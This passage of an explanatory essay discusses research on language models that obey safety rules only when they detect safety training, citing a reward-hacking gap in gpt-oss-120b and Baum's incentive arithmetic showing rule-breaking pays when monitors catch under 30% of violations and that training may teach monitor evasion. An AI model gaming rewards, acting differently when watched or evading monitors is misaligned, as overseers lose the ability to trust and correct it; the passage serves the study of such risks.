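However, gpt-oss-120b went through safety training before its release, and it had a gap of 33 points before Redwood taught it to hack anything. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that a model that can tell safety training from ordinary tasks can learn to obey safety rules only during safety training. Suppose a model earns 1 point for finishing a task and loses 2 if a monitor catches it breaking a rule. If it finishes 40% of tasks when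 it obeys the rule and all of them when it breaks it, breaking the rule earns more points on average whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. A monitor that catches half of all violations removes the incentive, but further training may teach the model to evade the monitor.

Baum's analysis shows what training can favour, but not how often real models end up that way. Measuring the same model's gap before and after safety training would be a more direct test, but Højmark and colleagues did not do this for o3.
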